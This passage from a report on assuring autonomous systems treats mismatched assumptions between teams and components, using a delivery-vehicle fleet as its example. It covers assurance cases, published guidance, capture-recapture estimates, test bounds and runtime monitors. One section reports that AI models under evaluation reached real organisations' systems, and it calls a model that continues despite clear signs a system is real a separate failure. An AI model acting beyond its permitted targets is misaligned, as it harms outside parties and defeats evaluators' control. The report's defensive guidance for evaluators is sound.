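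Heng's results are similar when one agent can have all the information. In a reanalysis of existing runs from TeamBench, a set of tasks for agent teams, the full team passed 36.0% and a fully informed single agent passed 31.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the vocabulary experiment, an agent that saw every term left no hidden conflicts in 40 tasks, while agents that each saw only two vocabularies left nine.

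A team has an advantage when one agent can't or shouldn't have all the information or authority a task requires. The TeamBench team beat a single agent that lacked the task specification by 13.4 percentage points. A company may also have good reasons to separate the agent that writes payments from the one that approves them, or it may have more material than fits into one context. Shen and colleagues' teams produced better business results but behaved less ethically.

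It therefore makes sense to build the single-agent version first and keep it as a baseline, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and to add a second agent only when somebody can state a reason that justifies the work of defining and testing the new hand-off. However, a single agent still depends on tools and people. If the delivery company's installation tool returns "success" when it has copied the files, one agent that does both jobs could reduce the margin too early in the same way.

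### What counts as inside a test

In 2026 Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Such evaluations should run in a purpose-built environment, and the task writers, the network operators and the model all depend on some idea of where that environment ends.

"Misconfigured" could refer to an ordinary defect, in which one component broke its own specification, such as a connection left open on a network that was required to be closed. It would be a conceptual integration fault if the people who wrote the task described every reachable system as part of the exercise because they expected the network to be closed, while the network's operators allowed outside access because they expected the task to name its permitted targets. Each group's work would be reasonable given its own assumption, but nothing would keep the model inside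 the test.

This could be a case of look-alike states, since a real organisation's computer and a simulated one may produce the same responses, but only the simulated one is a valid target. If nothing in the model's context distinguishes the two, better reasoning will not help the model tell them apart. But if the trace contains clear signs that a system was real and the model continued anyway, the mismatch explains only how the model reached that system, and the decision to continue is a separate failure.

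Differing assumptions about the boundary are therefore a plausible explanation, but the word "misconfigured" is not enough to establish it. To check, investigators would need the task instructions, the network's specification and the traces, and would have to ask each group what it had expected the other to prevent. Evaluators can ask the same question before a run. They can also list the permitted targets, have software outside the model block everything else, and confirm that the block works by trying to reach a harmless outside address that they control.

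## Deciding whether the search has been sufficient

A company can use every method described so far and still miss some mismatches. Whoever approves or rejects a release therefore has to judge how many mismatches the company has probably missed, and how much harm those could do before anyone notices.

### What the assurance case should claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. No evidence could support the claim that a fleet has no conceptual mismatches, because a single unrecorded assumption might make it false. The delivery company could make two narrower claims:

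- **Known mismatches.** The company has removed or contained every known mismatch that could injure someone or block a traffic lane. This applies to at most 200 vehicles of one model, running the listed software versions in one city.
- **Unknown mismatches.** The company has searched thoroughly enough that an unknown mismatch is unlikely to cause serious harm before somebody detects it.

The claim about known mismatches is fairly easy to check, since each mismatch should have an owner, a repair and a test result. The claim about unknown mismatches depends on how good the search was, and each search method supports part of that claim but leaves some doubt.

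| Method | What it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption register | The teams agree on every listed item | They may share a false belief or have left an item out |
| Hazard analysis | Analysts have asked how each command could cause harm | Nobody may have thought of the event that triggers it |
| Contract checks | The written assumptions and guarantees fit together | One word may cover two meanings |
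| Integration tests | The assembled system worked in the tested situations | The simulator may contain the same misconception |
| Injected mismatches | The tests detect these particular mismatches | Unknown ones may be harder to detect |
| Review of agents' traces | Each hand-off in the sample carried the necessary facts | The agents may behave differently next time |

The evidence is weaker than it looks if several methods rely on the same source. Suppose the register, the contracts and the simulator all take the sensor's position from one drawing. If the drawing is wrong, all three will be wrong but still agree. The assurance case should therefore state the source of each piece of evidence.

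The company also needs to decide whether to investigate each doubt, accept it and explain why, or limit the release so that the doubt no longer matters. For example, if nobody has tested more than eight vehicles in a power cut, the company could start with eight, which its four operators can help within 5 minutes.

### What published guidance asks for

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for building a safety case. Version 1.1, which the University of York published in July 2026, has eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to verification. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that a company fills in with its own evidence. Some patterns include a separate argument for why a reader should trust a list, such as the hazard list.

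Several of the activities deal with assumptions and interactions:

- Developers have to state their assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will operate. In one example, a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and the company has to validate and record what it assumed about both vehicles' brakes and the road's friction.
- Analysts break each scenario into steps and look for interactions with anything in the surroundings, including people and objects that have nothing to do with the task.
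- At each decision, analysts compare the real situation with what the system believes, and consider every option open to the system.
- When engineers divide a safety requirement among components, they have to check that the new requirements preserve its meaning. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the "semantic gaps" can be larger for autonomous systems than for traditional ones.

Comparing belief with reality comes close to searching for conceptual mismatches, but the comparison has to be detailed enough. In the guidance's example, a robot meets an object, and analysts record only whether the object is there and whether the robot believes it is. This comparison would miss Mismatch A, because an obstacle is in front of the vehicle and the planner has registered one. The analysts would find the fault only if they also compared the distances.

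The guidance covers a single autonomous system before deployment and does not explicitly consider the extra problems of several systems working together, so Mismatch B is easy to miss. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using independent review or further analysis, such as simulation, to check that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. They give no method for estimating how many scenarios are missing and no minimum number of tests.

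The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, comes closer to mismatch B in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One objective is that interactions preserve safety even when the interacting items are "behaving according to their design intent". The Club's example is a manufacturer that has sold many self-driving vehicles in one area. Engineers may not think to list these vehicles as interacting items, since they are all the same product. The Club expects a company to justify how many vehicles its tests include and how they start, but does not suggest a number.

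The Club deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that its objectives apply widely, and it leaves users to explain how they have interpreted them. It also acknowledges that the objectives are not yet "proven through use". It is more specific about less critical systems, for which a company may spend less effort on an objective but should not drop it, and should record any plausible technique it decided not to use and why. This record is worth requesting before a release because it shows where the search was less thorough.

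The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components* shows the gap most clearly. It calls for sufficient confidence that engineers have dealt with unsafe interactions but, like the entry on interaction deviations, lists its methods only as "To be determined". A company that follows all this guidance will have asked many of the right questions but will still need its own rule for when to stop searching.

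### Estimating how many mismatches remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Reviewers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, on mismatches. Suppose the company's own engineers find 18 mismatches and an outside team, working independently, finds 12. Six are on both lists. The outside team has found a third of the mismatches that the engineers found. If it has also found a third of all the mismatches, the total is

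18 × 12 / 6 = 36.

The two teams together know of 18 + 12 − 6 = 24 mismatches, so about 12 of the estimated 36 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. With four mismatches in common, the estimated total would be 54, and with eight it would be 27.

The calculation assumes that every mismatch is equally easy to find. But reviewers tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The next table shows a system with 90 mismatches that would produce the same counts.

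| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mismatches | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Found by the company's engineers | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Found by the outside team | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Found by both | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The engineers find one in seven of the hard mismatches and the outside team finds one in twelve, so on average only one of the 84 appears on both lists. The estimate is still 36, but 66 mismatches remain undiscovered instead of 12.

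Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since the 1990s. In 2000, Lionel Briand and three colleagues compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections. When there were too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand's team recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. They studied software defects in general. Conceptual mismatches may well vary more in how hard they are to find, because some are visible in a document while others depend on things people never thought to write down.

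The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only at units and the other only at staffing, their lists will hardly overlap, however few mismatches there are. The overlap also shrinks if the teams describe one mismatch in different words and count it twice. No version of the estimate can include mismatches that neither team could have found, such as those that depend on a false belief everyone shares.

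A third review can test this estimate. If the total is 36 and a new team finds 12 mismatches, about eight should already be known and four should be new. If nine of the 12 are new, the estimate was probably much too low. The company should also consider what harm the new ones could cause, because one undiscovered mismatch that injures people matters more than a dozen that delay parcels.

### What failure-free tests can show

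As with the warehouse robot's 30 successful runs, trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3/n for a large number n of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 in 1,000. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on how often the company will use the system. If each of the 200 vehicles makes 30 deliveries a day, one failure in 1,000 deliveries would mean six failures a day. To show that the fleet would have less than one failure a year, the company would need about 6.6 million deliveries without a failure, which would take the whole fleet three years. Tests alone therefore cannot show before release that the failure rate is very low.

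The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. Repeating one simulated delivery 3,000 times adds little to the first run. The full fleet could make 3,000 real deliveries in half a day, but without a power cut they would provide no evidence about mismatch B. The relevant trial for that fault is a power cut affecting the whole fleet.

The bound assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so it lapses when something changes that could affect that rate:

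- **A component changes.** A vehicle with mismatch A could pass all 3,000 trials with a margin of 1.5 m, then hit the obstacle every time once the planning team reduces the margin to 1 m.
- **The fleet grows.** Four operators can cope with any number of power cuts if the fleet has eight vehicles, but not with a single one if it has 200.
- **The place changes.** On an icy street where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s needs 20 m to stop instead of 12 m.

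The company can argue on engineering grounds that a change is harmless, for example because it affects only the colour of the vehicles, but the 3,000 earlier trials don't prove this. The count also starts again after a repair. If trial 2,000 fails and engineers correct the software, the 1,999 clean trials before it tested a different system.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Monitors can check some assumptions after release. The next table gives four examples for the delivery fleet.

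| Recorded assumption | What a monitor can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distances start at the bumper | The gap after each stop, using a separate short-range sensor | Errors in distances to objects that the vehicle passes |
| The brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² | Deceleration at each stop | Ice further along the road |
| At most eight vehicles need help at once | The number of open requests | A power cut that is about to start |
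| Operators check the picture before sending "proceed" | The time between the picture and the command | Whether the operator understood the picture |

A monitor can check only assumptions that somebody has recorded, but measuring results can also reveal the effects of unrecorded ones. If the vehicle regularly stops 0.3 m from obstacles instead of 1.5 m, something is wrong, even if nobody has thought about where distances are measured from.

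Hawkins and colleagues recommend that a monitor be independent of the components it checks, though it may use the same inputs. Sharing inputs is risky because the monitor can miss a conceptual mismatch. If the monitor and the planner both wrongly treat the distance reported by perception as a distance from the bumper, the monitor will approve every stop.

Choosing the limits is also difficult. The monitor often cannot measure a condition directly, so engineers have to use a substitute. In one of the guidance's examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, and the system uses the wipers' switch to high speed as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the permitted maximum. If conditions fluctuate around a limit, an alarm may switch on and off repeatedly, so it can be better to keep it on for a minimum time.

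Stopping is not always a safe response to an alarm. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the examples of a car stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. Hawkins and colleagues describe alternatives, including keeping all of a system's functions but using them under narrower conditions, or giving up some functions. For instance, a delivery vehicle whose brakes achieve only 2 m/s² could slow to 4 m/s, at which it needs 6 m to stop.

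Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 8 m/s, a vehicle travels 280 m in that time. And if an alarm triggers help requests from all 200 vehicles, the monitor has recreated mismatch B. The response to each alarm therefore needs its own hazard analysis, for one vehicle and for the whole fleet.

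The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes this immediate response from a slower one, which is needed when monitoring routinely detects vehicles outside their intended conditions. The company then needs to change something, such as the requirements, the assumptions behind its tests or the operators' training.

### Commands that are safe but defeat the mission

A monitor may also use too narrow a definition of an acceptable command. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied simulated vehicles that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal within a fuel budget. They deliberately introduced faulty commands that, for example, made a vehicle skip a checkpoint or waste fuel. Many of these commands carried no immediate risk of a collision, so checking only driving safety gave no basis for rejecting them.

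Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the vehicle stays safe and can still complete its mission. They ran each method 108 times:

| Monitor | Detection rate for mission problems | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Driving safety only, looking ahead | 0% | 48% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

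The monitor that checked only the current state detected many problems but often reacted too late, so it completed no more missions than runs with no monitor. The combined monitor completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight, so predicting beyond four steps added little. In runs without deliberate faults, it rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

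Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 runs in which the mission failed even though their monitor was active. In all 30, the fallback controller, which slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, had taken over. In 24, the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit. A company should therefore test a monitor together with the response it triggers.

These results come from one simulator and faults the researchers designed, so they do not show how often such commands occur on real roads. But the same gap could easily arise between two teams if the mission team assumes the safety monitor rejects bad routes, while the monitor's designers assume every route it receives makes sense for the mission. A delivery vehicle could then follow a collision-free detour until its battery ran out in a traffic lane.

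### Signs of an inadequate search

Some warning signs are visible without any knowledge of the code:

- Each new review still finds about as many new mismatches as the one before.
- People discovered the most serious mismatches by accident, for example during a demonstration, and nobody has asked why the planned checks missed them.
- Nearly all the known mismatches are of one kind, such as units, with none about timing, people or fleet size.
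- Remote operators and maintenance staff took no part.
- The company stopped searching because the release date had arrived, without having decided beforehand what would count as enough.
- The assurance case lists no open doubts, or lists them without owners.

None of these proves that a dangerous mismatch remains, but several together are a good reason to refuse the release or limit it until another team has searched. A short list of mismatches is harder to interpret because it could result from a well-designed system or a poor search. The company can tell the two apart more easily by planting mismatches and checking whether its reviewers find them.

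### Changes that reopen the search

An approval applies to the system that the company examined. The next table lists changes that should reopen at least part of the search.

| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New software or a retrained model | Every assumption that neighbouring components make about its output |
| A moved sensor, new brakes or a heavier load | Distances, stopping gaps and the geometry in the simulator |
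| A smaller safety margin or fewer operators | Mismatches that the old margin or staffing may have hidden |
| More vehicles | Queues, shared limits and events that affect all vehicles at once |
| A new city or season | Operating conditions, local rules and the mix of situations in the tests |
| New instructions for operators | What operators now take each message and command to mean |
| An accident, a near miss or repeated alarms | The assumption that failed, and others from the same source |

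The Safety Critical Systems Club advises companies to consider the combined effect of all changes since users last had training, because small changes may add up to a system very different from the one users learned.

The company also has to consider the period when only some vehicles have been updated. Updating a few vehicles first limits the damage from an unknown fault, but the old and new versions must be able to work together. If an update fails, engineers often restore the previous version, but the Club warns that this may be undesirable when the update was meant to repair a serious flaw. In the delivery company's planner update, for example, a vehicle that went back to the old planner but kept the smaller margin would hit the next obstacle, so the company has to restore the old margin first or keep that vehicle parked until the update succeeds.
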